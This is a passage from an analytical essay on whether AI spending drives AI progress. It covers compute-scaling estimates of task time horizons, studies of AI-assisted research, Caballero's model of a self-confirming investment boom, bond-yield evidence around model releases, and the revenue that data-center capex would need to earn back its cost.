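Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the theory on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within a family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, so A stays fixed while C varies. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope for both families.

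The lines were fairly straight over about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 90.6 percent of the variation left after each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level (R² = 0.906). The lines flattened at the top. One likely reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text, which left the largest model with relatively little data for its size. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

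This is moderately good evidence about training compute. Most of the time horizons were estimates from benchmark scores, and the direct measurements for Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. A curve with diminishing returns also fit slightly better than the straight line, with an R² of 0.972. More importantly, the test did not cover whether more experiments produce better algorithms. With λ/β at 0.95, the path from experiments to algorithms accounts for almost half of the claimed effect of compute.

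### The 2025 forecast and what has happened since

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, which the news site The Information had reported that September. On that path, OpenAI's compute would grow at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterward. A one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, the date projected from the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need falls in the slow years. With diminishing returns, the delays would be longer still, and even a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

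The seven-month trend is now out of date. In January METR (2026) revised its set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Measurements above 16 hours had been unreliable, so in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the results using much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working month is about two doublings longer than a working week, so if this pace holds, the horizon will reach one month around the middle of 2027.

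OpenAI's spending has not slowed either. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute spending is tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. The slowdown was not forecast to happen until about 2028, so nobody yet knows whether it would delay progress as much as the rule implies.

The recent speed-up is a problem for strict proportionality, though. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as a year earlier, OpenAI's compute grows by a factor of about 4.2 a year, compared with roughly 3.3 in the years up to 2025. Under the rule, the time horizon would then double only about every six months, whereas METR finds a doubling time of 3.6 months.

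Some of the gap may come from measurement. METR thought its January tasks probably reflected a slightly different trend from the old ones, and OpenAI's total spending is an imperfect guide to its research compute. Some may also come from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and math, where a computer can check the answers. Labs that shift compute into a more productive kind of training can progress faster than their total compute grows, but only until little compute is left to shift.

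Models can also use compute after training, and Bengio and colleagues describe large gains on complex problems when models use more of it before answering. Neither C nor E includes this compute, so the formula may count gains from longer runs on more chips as algorithmic progress.

### What slower spending would do

Suppose that each year spending on compute doubles and compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4. Total compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 a year, or about 1.49 doublings. Higher spending accounts for one doubling, and cheaper compute accounts for the other 0.49.

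If the growth rate of spending halves, spending contributes half a doubling and the total falls by about a third, to 0.99 doublings. If spending stays flat, the total falls by about two thirds, to the 0.49 doublings from cheaper compute. Under the proportional rule, growth in the time horizon slows by the same fractions.

| Yearly spending on compute | Yearly growth of compute | Doubling time, starting from 7 months | Doubling time, starting from 3.6 months |
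| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles | 2.8 times | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| Grows 41 percent | 2.0 times | about 10.5 months | about 5.4 months |
| Stays flat | 1.4 times | about 21 months | about 11 months |

Flat budgets would therefore slow progress but not stop it. The size of the slowdown depends heavily on the 1.4 figure. If higher chip and memory prices reduced that figure to 1.2, flat spending would slow compute growth by almost four fifths.

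"Spending" in the table is what labs pay each year for the compute they use. A change in capex takes longer to have the same effect, because machines from earlier years keep running. Suppose capex has doubled every year, machines last five years, and capex then stops growing. Compute in service still grows about 1.9 times in the first year, 1.65 times in the second and 1.5 times in the third. Growth doesn't slow to 1.4 times until the fifth year. A seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about 11 months in the first year, well short of 21 months. The delay between ordering machines and switching them on would postpone even that first increase.

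### How much of the compute goes to research

Much AI capital spending never becomes research compute. Cloud companies rent some of their machines to ordinary businesses and use others for their own search engines and advertising. Epoch AI concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Frontier labs also need machines to serve their customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research, about 60 percent of the total, and $2.7 billion on running models for customers.

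If frontier labs received 40 percent of new AI compute, an illustrative figure, and used 60 percent of it for research, then $24 of every $100 spent on AI machines would support research. The proportional rule concerns growth, so a low share does not by itself weaken it. If research always received 24 percent, research compute would grow as fast as the total.

Changes in the research share of compute do matter. If a lab's compute grows 2.8 times in a year while the research share falls from 60 to 40 percent, research compute grows only about 1.9 times, and its growth rate is about 40 percent lower than that of total compute. Something like this may be happening at Anthropic. Epoch AI reports that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. After a year or more of very fast revenue growth, serving customers probably accounts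 for a larger part of that spending than in 2025.

The labs' share of the world's compute can also change. The computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. OpenAI's and Anthropic's budgets are growing faster than that, so their share is probably rising. A share that started at 40 percent and rose by half each year would reach 100 percent in a little over two years. After that, the labs' compute could grow only as fast as the total supply. A boom in capex might therefore affect frontier research less now than it will around 2028 or 2029.

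### Whether AI researchers can replace compute

The proportional rule depends on the assumption that compute, not research labor, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple. It rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more hardware.

They also considered the case where human researchers matter. OpenAI's staff has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year, much more slowly than its compute. Even when they gave labor about two thirds of the weight in algorithmic research, halving the growth of compute slowed the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. The result barely changed because human labor had contributed little of the growth. AI systems that do research might multiply far faster than human staff, in which case labor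 could matter much more.

How much more progress the extra spending buys depends on whether extra researchers can make progress without extra experiments. A thousand new researchers sharing the same chips would mostly wait their turn. But better researchers could waste fewer runs, or learn from small experiments what others learn only from large ones. Ho and Whitfill think the existing evidence is weaker than most people realize, and they propose experiments to settle the question.

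Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of this directly in *TasteVal*. They gave 20 AI models eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Each attempt could use one high-end AI chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, at least two to a problem, and the best expert attempt on each problem became the baseline. If a model needs 20 hours to match a result that took the expert 40, its compute multiplier is two.

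Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since then.

In the equation for algorithmic progress, choosing better experiments has the same effect as increasing E. Doubling every three months means growing sixteenfold in a year, far faster than any spending plan. If this also held for the labs' own research, spending would soon matter much less to the pace of progress.

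This result probably carries over to frontier research only in part. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring how much compute they used, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. The problems also came with a fast and reliable score, which frontier research usually lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems, the multipliers of two models roughly halved, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. They also had a model classify 540 of the models' solutions by originality, and none contained a newly invented component. None of the human solutions did either, so the lack of invention may be due to the 40-hour length of the projects as much as to the limits of AI.

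These gains also cannot explain why time horizons began to grow faster in 2024. A lab benefits from a model's choice of experiments mainly when the model chooses better than the lab's own researchers, and the best models did not pass the expert baseline until 2026. Even Claude Opus 4.8, released that year, scored 0.84.

Other tests suggest that AI helps researchers considerably but does not replace them. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a training script run faster with help from one of two Claude models. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others did in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Newsroom America reports that another METR study, in November, found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Yet when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff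 judged none of the designs useful. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, while humans agreed with each other an estimated 77 percent of the time.

Automating only part of AI research speeds it up by a limited amount, because the slowest step limits the overall speed. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls this Amdahl's law, after a rule in computing. If AI does 80 percent of the work a hundred times faster and the other 20 percent takes as long as before, the whole project runs less than five times faster. METR (2026) considered it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, could fully automate AI research.

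Full automation of AI research could change the answer. Tom Cunningham and colleagues modeled what it would take for AI to keep improving its own algorithms on a fixed stock of hardware. They estimated that AI's contribution to research was about 60 percent of what was needed. Jaffe and Sherburn added the gains from better experiments to the model. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, progress would sustain itself over most of the range of assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If people still received a third of research spending, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30 percent of the budget. OpenAI's experiments probably took a larger share than that in 2024.

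Automating AI research also takes chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents about every month, measured at customer prices. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, chose experiments about 1.4 times as efficiently when it did more thinking between them. The total cost was 53 percent higher, and the efficiency gain was not statistically significant. When a lab replaces human labor with AI labor, more of its research depends on its compute budget. Spending could then have a stronger effect on progress, even as each chip accomplishes more.

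### Falling prices for the same performance

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop.

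This figure measures the price of running a finished model, not the cost of creating a better one, so it doesn't show that more chips are unnecessary. GPT-5.6 Luna matched a score that o3-mini had already reached. Some of the decline may also reflect pricing. Costs fall 66 percent a quarter when a level of performance is new and 32 percent a quarter two years later, possibly because companies charge a premium until competitors catch up.

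The efficiency of training has probably improved more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that better algorithms multiply effective training compute by about 3.5 each year, with a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 37. Reaching the frontier has also remained expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models.

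Cheaper AI could weaken the link between spending and progress. A lab that needs fewer chips to serve its existing customers can use the rest for research, so it could keep improving its models for a while on a flat budget. But lower prices also attract new uses. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that usage is growing faster than costs are falling, so total spending keeps rising. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. If customers use all the freed capacity, none is left for research, and if their payments finance more machines, the efficiency gains add to the spending boom.

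More spending therefore very likely speeds up AI progress, but probably by less than the proportional rule implies, at least while labs are still getting much better at using their machines. If, for illustration, half of the current growth in time horizon comes from sources that do not depend on spending, flat spending would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to about 5.4, compared with 11 under the proportional rule. The true fraction could be higher or lower, and it may change as AI takes over more of the research.

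## Working out when a boom can confirm its own forecasts

Optimism can raise investment, and investment can improve AI, but a boom confirms investors' forecasts only if companies still find the machines worth keeping and replacing after the optimism fades. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, MIT economist Ricardo Caballero (2026) works out when that would happen. He describes an economy that can settle at either a low or a high stock of capital, and asks whether a boom can move it from the low one to the high one. The paper came out in January, and a July revision changed its main conclusion. In the revised version, a boom can succeed only if investors overestimate the returns on AI capital for a while.

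### The parts of the model

The model begins with AI capital that does workers' tasks. Ordinarily, each new machine adds less than the one before, because the same number of workers has to operate more and more machines. A data center running AI models also adds to the workforce. Caballero writes output Y as

Y = A × Kc^α × N^(1−α), with N = 1 + γ × Kℓ

Here Kc is conventional capital, such as buildings and ordinary machinery, and Kℓ is AI capital. N is effective labor, with the human workforce counted as 1. The number γ measures how good AI capital is at workers' tasks, and A and α are constants.

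While capital is scarce, wages are low and replacing workers with AI is unprofitable. Once total capital passes a level called K_AI, companies build AI capital and conventional capital in step, and earnings per unit of capital stay constant instead of falling. Earnings per unit fall again once the economy can absorb no more AI because it lacks data, power or organizations able to use it.

The second part concerns saving. Workers in the model spend all their wages. Owners hold all the capital and value wealth for its own sake, so they save more as they grow richer. AI shifts income from workers to owners and thereby raises saving, which lowers the interest rate. When owners' wealth W is constant, the rate is

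R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where ρ is the owners' impatience and θ is how much they value wealth. If θ were zero, the rate would be the same at every level of wealth, and the economy would normally have only one place to settle.

Finally, investment rises with Tobin's q, the ratio of capital's market value to its replacement cost. Total capital K changes according to

dK/dt = K(ψ log q − δ)

where δ is the share of capital that wears out each year and ψ is how strongly investment responds to prices. Capital stays constant when q equals e^(δ/ψ), which is about 1.13 with the parameters behind Caballero's figures. If investors push q up to 1.2, capital grows about 2.3 percent a year.

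### A low state, a threshold and a high state

Owners keep replacing their capital as long as its yearly earnings d(K) cover its yearly cost. The economy can stay at a level of capital where the two are equal:

d(K) = q̄ × [δ + ρ / (1 + θq̄K)]

Here q̄ is the valuation that keeps capital constant. The cost on the right is made up of wear and interest. It falls steadily as K rises because richer owners accept a lower interest rate. Earnings on the left fall, level off, then fall again. If AI is productive enough and the economy can absorb enough of it, the two sides are equal at three levels of capital. The values below come from the parameters in the July version.

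| | Low state | Threshold | High state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital (low state = 100) | 100 | 111 | 133 |
| Output (low state = 100) | 100 | 104 | 111 |
| Wage (low state = 100) | 100 | 101 | 104 |
| Workers' share of output | 67% | 65% | 62% |
| Real interest rate | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

Between the low state and the threshold, capital earns less than it costs, so owners let it run down. Once the economy passes the threshold, capital earns more than it costs, so owners keep adding to it until the economy reaches the high state, even without further optimism.

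### Why rational investors stay at the low state

Capital takes time to build, but its price can jump immediately, so investors in the low state could start a boom just by paying more for existing capital.

Capital in the low state earns just enough to justify its normal price, so a buyer who pays more gets too low a return unless the price keeps rising. Only one path of prices leads to the high state. Caballero traced it backward and found that it ends at the threshold, so no starting price leads to the high state when there is less capital than that. A price above normal would eventually leave the owners nothing to live on, or bear no relation to what the capital can earn. Rational investors foresee this and pay the normal price, so the economy stays in the low state, even though both workers and owners would be better off in the high state.

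The proof depends on assumptions about how prices can move, for example that they never circle back to where they started. Caballero checked these assumptions numerically for one set of parameters, so the result may not hold for every economy of this kind.

### How long the overvaluation has to last

Caballero describes investors' overoptimism as a belief wedge, x, the extra return they expect from AI capital beyond what it actually pays. If capital returns 3 percent and the wedge is 5 percentage points, investors expect 8 percent. They bid up the price of capital, q, and companies build more than they would if investors were rational.

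The boom can head for the high state only while the wedge is above a minimum, which depends on how much capital the economy already has:

x*(K) = θ × (d − q̄δ) × (K_M − max(K, K_AI))

K_M is the threshold, and d is the level of earnings while companies are deploying AI. Before deployment begins, the minimum is flat because the belief must be enough to get investors past K_AI, wherever they start. Capital is hardest to justify at K_AI because its earnings fall furthest short of its cost there. Beyond K_AI, each additional unit of capital makes owners richer and more willing to save, so the minimum falls in a straight line and reaches zero at K_M.

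In the July example, capital at K_AI earns 8.90 percent a year and costs 9.04 percent. A wedge of 0.29 percentage points is enough to close the gap. But with a wedge barely above that, q hardly exceeds its normal level and capital grows very slowly, while the belief is already fading.

Investors learn from the returns they receive. If the extra return never appears, the wedge shrinks according to

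x(t) = x0 / (1 + h0 × t)

where x0 is the starting wedge, t is time in years and h0 is the learning gain, the weight that investors at first give to new evidence. The gain is high when investors are unsure of their initial belief and low when returns are too erratic to teach them much. The boom succeeds if capital crosses the threshold before the wedge falls below the minimum.

As an illustration, suppose the starting wedge is 6 percent and the minimum is 4 percent. With a learning gain of 0.2 a year, the wedge reaches 4 percent when 6 / (1 + 0.2t) = 4, so the belief lasts 2.5 years before it is too small. With a gain of 0.5, it lasts one year. Other starting wedges give these times:

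| Starting wedge | Learning gain 0.2 | Learning gain 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.25 years | 0.5 years |
| 6% | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| 8% | 5 years | 2 years |
| 12% | 10 years | 4 years |

Raising the belief from 6 to 8 percent doubles how long it lasts and also makes companies build faster. The beliefs would last longer if the minimum fell along the way. If new AI capital had lowered the minimum to 3 percent by the middle of the third year, the 6 percent belief with the slower learning would last until at least the end of the fifth.

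If investors learn fast enough, no boom can confirm its own forecasts, because an economy can only build so fast. In the July example, capital would need more than four years to reach the threshold even if owners invested everything they earned. AI companies have a similar problem, since a data center can take three years to build and investors see results every quarter.

The formula also leaves out luck, because it assumes investors see exactly the evidence that an extra return of zero would produce on average. A few unusually profitable early years could make a mistaken belief last longer, and a bad first year could end a boom that would otherwise have succeeded.

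### Who gains and who loses

If the boom succeeds, workers end up with higher wages but a smaller share of output. A worker's wage depends on the amount of conventional capital per unit of effective labor, human or artificial. That ratio never falls in the model, because companies build conventional capital alongside AI.

Owners also end up richer, but they finance the machines by cutting their own consumption, and they never get the extra return they expected. Part of the wealth they hold while q is high disappears when prices return to normal. In the July example, owners consume about 12 percent more in the high state than in the low one.

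If the boom fails, owners make the same sacrifices without reaching the high state. Once the wedge drops below the minimum, the price of capital falls at once to a level consistent with the low state. Owners no longer replace every machine that wears out, so capital gradually shrinks to where it began. Wages return to their starting level without falling below it.

Workers are protected in the model because of its assumptions, so the result should not reassure anyone about a real bust. Every worker has a job at the going wage, none has a pension invested in AI companies, and there are no lenders whose failure could cause a recession. The model also has only one wage, so it cannot show a translator or programmer losing income while the average holds steady.

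### From rational optimism to necessary overvaluation

In January, Caballero had argued that high valuations could be rational but fragile. If all investors became optimistic together, their combined investment would move the economy to the high state and justify the high prices they paid. A loss of confidence could reverse the boom in the same way. Lower prices would reduce investment, capital would shrink, and the pessimists would be right. This mechanism worked only if investment responded to prices neither too weakly nor too strongly.

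Caballero kept this argument in a February version, which added that interest rates would stay high early in the boom and fall sharply only later. By June Caballero had dropped the argument, and the transition now required a temporary overvaluation. The July revision kept that conclusion and attributed the optimism to investors who are still learning about a new technology.

A change in the accounting for owners' consumption probably explains the reversal. In January, consumption followed an approximate rule based on owners' wealth. In July, it is whatever income remains after they pay for investment, so a boom directly reduces it. With this stricter accounting, no rational path leads from the low state to the high one.

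Under the January argument, AI optimism would be fully self-fulfilling, since investors who expect high returns from the transition get them. Under the July argument, investors cause a lasting change, so a prediction in 2026 that the world will keep a large stock of AI capital may be right, but those who buy the capital that year expecting an exceptional return are wrong. Caballero compares this with the internet, which became economically important even though the share prices of the dot-com boom did not last.

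The July investors are not necessarily foolish, however. People who update their beliefs correctly do not expect to be disappointed, because if they did, they would already have lowered their forecasts. Caballero notes that his main case can also describe reasonable investors who faced real uncertainty about AI and were unlucky.

### When optimism makes no difference

Optimism decides the outcome only if both a low and a high state exist. In May, Caballero examined what would remove either state. If AI capital is productive enough, the low state disappears. Rational investors would then build the capital anyway, so an optimistic forecast would be correct but not self-fulfilling. If AI is not productive enough, becomes obsolete too quickly or costs too much to finance, the high state disappears, and every boom eventually returns to the low state. Government deficits can also remove the high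 state by using up savings that would otherwise pay for AI.

With the July parameters, the range in which optimism matters is narrow. Raising AI's productivity γ by about 4 percent removes the low state, and lowering it by about 5 percent removes the high one. But Caballero chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism, not to fit data. In the January example, the high state had about 3.5 times as much capital as the low one, compared with 1.3 times in July. The time scale is not realistic either. In the July example of a failed boom, the wedge starts at 5 percent and takes more than 16 years to become too small.

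The model therefore cannot show whether the AI boom will confirm itself. Applying it requires knowing how much capital is needed to reach the threshold and how far investors' expectations exceed the true return, and neither can be observed during a boom. Caballero called the January version a "possibility argument", and that description still applies.

Real AI capital differs from the capital in the model in at least two ways. First, chips wear out fast. In the July example, 5 percent of all capital wears out each year, which may suit an economy of mostly buildings and ordinary machines. Wachter and Wachter assumed 25 percent for the largest AI spenders. If depreciation in the example rises from 5 to 5.2 percent, with everything else unchanged, the high state disappears. AI capital makes up about 11 percent of the total in the example, so if it alone wore out at 25 percent a year, the average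 would be about 7 percent.

A high state could still exist if AI capital earned enough to pay for its faster wear. But the capital would last a much shorter time than the model suggests. If machines wear out at 25 percent a year, half are gone in about two and a half years, so companies would have to keep buying just to stay above the threshold. The buildings and power lines would last longer.

Second, the technology in the model is fixed, but researchers use real data centers to improve AI. That could make a boom much easier to confirm. Raising γ from 0.42 to 0.43 in the July example cuts the capital growth needed to reach the threshold from 11 percent to about 3.5 percent. A failed boom could also leave more behind than it does in the model, since algorithms don't wear out the way chips do. But better technology also makes existing machines obsolete sooner, which raises depreciation. Caballero's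 model does not show which effect would be larger.

Because technology is fixed in the model, success also means only that AI capital pays for its own upkeep in the high state, which is close to the financial forecast. The technical forecast could come true in either state, because researchers might make AI far more capable during a boom that ends in a collapse.

### Booms that only reflect learning

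Share prices can rise and fall without any self-fulfilling process. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, describes a new technology whose productivity nobody knows at first. Companies try it on a small scale, and good early results raise their share prices. At that stage the technology's risks hardly affect the rest of the economy, so investors can protect themselves by also holding other shares.

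As wide adoption becomes likely, investors are less protected from the technology's problems, because those problems would now hurt nearly every company. They demand a higher return for bearing the risk, so share prices fall even though the technology works. Pástor and Veronesi found this pattern in American railroads before the Civil War and in internet companies around 2000.

In one model, investors learn how productive a technology is, but their optimism does not affect its productivity. If AI followed this pattern, a crash in AI shares would not prove that investors had been foolish or that their enthusiasm had created the technology. In Caballero's model, high prices can also pay for capital that moves the economy to a different state. Prices could follow much the same path in either model, so a crash alone cannot show which one applies. We would also need to know how much AI capital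 companies would have kept without the boom.

### Booms that depend on coordination

In coordination models, each company's investment is profitable only if others invest too. For example, a railroad is profitable only if enough factories use it, and the factories may be profitable only if there is a railroad. Paul Rosenstein-Rodan used this idea in 1943 to explain why poor regions had trouble industrializing, and Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny turned it into a formal model in 1989.

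Suppose a chipmaker and a power company are each deciding whether to invest $10 billion. Each would get back $15 billion if both invest, a profit of $5 billion, but only $6 billion if it invests alone, a loss of $4 billion. If each expects the other to invest, both will, and if each expects the other not to, neither will, so both expectations prove correct.

If a company thinks the other will invest with probability p, it expects to earn 15p + 6(1 − p) billion dollars by investing. That exceeds $10 billion when p is above 4/9, or about 44 percent. Confidence above this level is enough to start the boom, even if no one overestimates anything.

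In Caballero's January argument, optimism could be self-fulfilling because each investor's optimism justified the others'. The July version still has two steady states, but rational investors starting from a given stock of capital have only one path. Shared optimism no longer helps them unless their expectations are also too high.

Parts of the AI build-out look like a coordination problem, much as chipmaking did under Moore's law, although long contracts can solve much of it. But coordination cannot create demand from final customers. If the two companies in the illustration earned only $9 billion each when both invested, the investment would be unprofitable whatever they both believed.

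### What interest rates suggest

Caballero's July model makes the testable prediction that the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) will rise during the boom, when owners postpone consumption to pay for machines. The rate should then settle below its original level in the high state, when owners have more wealth and save more.

Standard theory suggests that news of AI progress should raise long-term interest rates. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) explains that people have less reason to save if AI is going to make everyone rich or kill everyone. A fall in long-term rates on such news would therefore be hard to explain under the standard theory, but would fit Caballero's high state.

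Long-term rates do seem to fall. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell on both ordinary and inflation-protected bonds.

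Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases into good and bad news about the pace of AI, using a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when general AI will arrive. The median forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. The fall in yields was statistically significant only around the 17 good-news releases.

To check whether the changes in yields around the 17 releases could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, they found a p-value of 0.007 for the 15 trading days on either side of a release and 0.04 for the 30 days on either side. Another test, which allows for labs timing their releases in response to one another, gave p-values of 0.03 and 0.12. The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter period and weaker for the longer one. Removing two or three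 releases could make the result statistically insignificant, although yields still tended to fall. Andrews and Farboodi first found the pattern in releases from 2023 and 2024, and their estimates for 2025 point in the same direction.

Caballero cites this as consistent with his model, since news of faster progress could lead investors to expect a richer high state with lower interest rates. Two other results fit the model less well. Around the releases that suggested faster progress, yields on inflation-protected bonds fell most at short maturities, where a boom already under way should raise them. Nvidia's share price mostly moved the same way around releases as around random dates, even though optimism in the model works by raising the price of AI capital.

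Yields may also have fallen because investors expect less economic growth after a release. Kung and Paron describe this conventional explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* but question it. Using a simple model, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have to lower expected yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points to explain the fall. Over 30 releases this would add up to about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe when yields responded mainly to good news about AI. The fall could also mean that investors see a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or an end to scarcity.

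The price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases, and yields on highly rated corporate bonds fell along with government yields. Both findings count against the idea that yields fell because AI would improve public finances and make government bonds safer. Caballero's saving channel remains a possible explanation, as does a related one in which AI makes shareholders richer at the expense of the more cautious households that hold bonds.

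The best evidence for the saving channel comes from comparing closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that keeps its model closed can charge for access, so more of the gains should go to owners, who save more. Andrews and Farboodi report that Björkegren found that yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. This is consistent with the possibility, raised by Caballero in May, that interest rates depend on who receives the income from AI. The support is modest because the releases are few and the leading open models came from different companies, including Meta and China's DeepSeek, so something other than openness may have caused the difference.

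## Telling overbuilding from justified building, and following a bust

An overbuild is capacity that doesn't earn back its cost over its useful life. This depends on how much the machines earn each year and how many years they keep earning it. Idle machines alone don't prove an overbuild, since a half-empty data center may fill up later. A full data center can also lose money if it charges too little.

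### What a year of building must earn

In June, forecasts of 2026 capex at the five largest spenders added up to $755 billion. Suppose investors want a yearly return r on a cost C, and the equipment lasts n years. The equal yearly amount that repays them is

A = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Recovering the $755 billion over five years with a 10 percent annual return takes about $199 billion a year. In the first year, $75.5 billion of that is the investors' return, and the other $124 billion or so repays part of the cost. The return then applies to a smaller balance, so more of each later payment goes toward the cost, and the fifth payment repays the last of it.

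| Useful life | Needed per year at a 10% return | Needed per year at a 15% return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two years | $435 billion | $464 billion |
| Three years | $304 billion | $331 billion |
| Five years | $199 billion | $225 billion |
| Six years | $173 billion | $199 billion |

These amounts must be left over after electricity, staff and other running costs. Shortening the assets' life from five years to three raises the requirement by half, while raising the return from 10 to 15 percent adds only about 13 percent. The requirement is lower if some of the money goes into buildings, which last longer than chips. If 35 percent goes into data centers that last 15 years, a rough assumption based on Alphabet's spending, the requirement falls to about $164 billion with five-year chips and $232 billion with three-year chips.

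OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026), and Anthropic's was $16.96 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). At that rate, the two companies together take in about $108 billion a year, before running costs. This total excludes AI services that cloud companies sell themselves and whatever Meta gains from better advertising.

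Today's revenue also comes from machines bought in earlier years, so it is fairer to compare it with what those machines cost. The five companies spent $607 billion in 2024 and 2025, about $300 billion more than they would have at their earlier pace. To pay off, that extra spending has to earn about $81 billion a year over five years, or about $123 billion a year over three. The labs' sales are large enough to make the 2024 and 2025 purchases look defensible, though much depends on running costs. The extra spending forecast for 2026 and 2027 would raise the amount needed over five years to nearly $490 billion a year.

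*AI's $1.5T Question*, by an investor writing as dcahn (2026), uses a simpler rule. It doubles the year's capex to allow for the margins of the cloud company and the AI company, which gives $1.5 trillion of customer revenue needed over the life of the equipment. Over five years, customers must pay $300 billion a year for one year's building.

### How long chips stay useful

Companies choose how many years to spread a server's cost over in their accounts. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* reports that hyperscalers lengthened this period from four years to five and six, which lowered their reported costs by billions of dollars a year, though Amazon later shortened its period. CTech reports that Meta now uses seven years for some servers that do not run AI. These choices change reported profits but not how long a machine earns more than it costs to run.

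Skeptics put the equipment's useful life at two or three years. Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* calculates that with a two-year life, only $125 billion of a $650 billion capex total for 2026 would add to the capital stock. The rest would offset depreciation of older equipment. With a three-year life, companies would have to replace a third of their machines every year just to maintain capacity.

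Rents in late 2026 suggest that AI chips have a longer useful life. At CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, prices for Nvidia's Ampere and Hopper chips, released in 2020 and 2022, rose 30 to 50 percent in a quarter, according to *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026). The television host Jim Cramer said CoreWeave's chief executive had told him that four-year-old chips would earn more the following year than in any year so far.

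This is good evidence that chips can earn money for five years or more while compute is scarce. In a glut, customers could choose newer chips that do more work for the same electricity, and the old ones might not earn enough to cover their running costs. A bust could therefore both lower the chips' rent and shorten their useful life.

### How companies overbuild when demand is real

Shipping shows that an industry can build too much even when its customers are real. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, Greenwood and Hanson (2013) studied ships that carry iron ore, coal and grain, using data from 1976 to 2011. A new ship takes 18 to 36 months to build, so when demand jumps, rents on existing ships rise sharply before new ones can be delivered.

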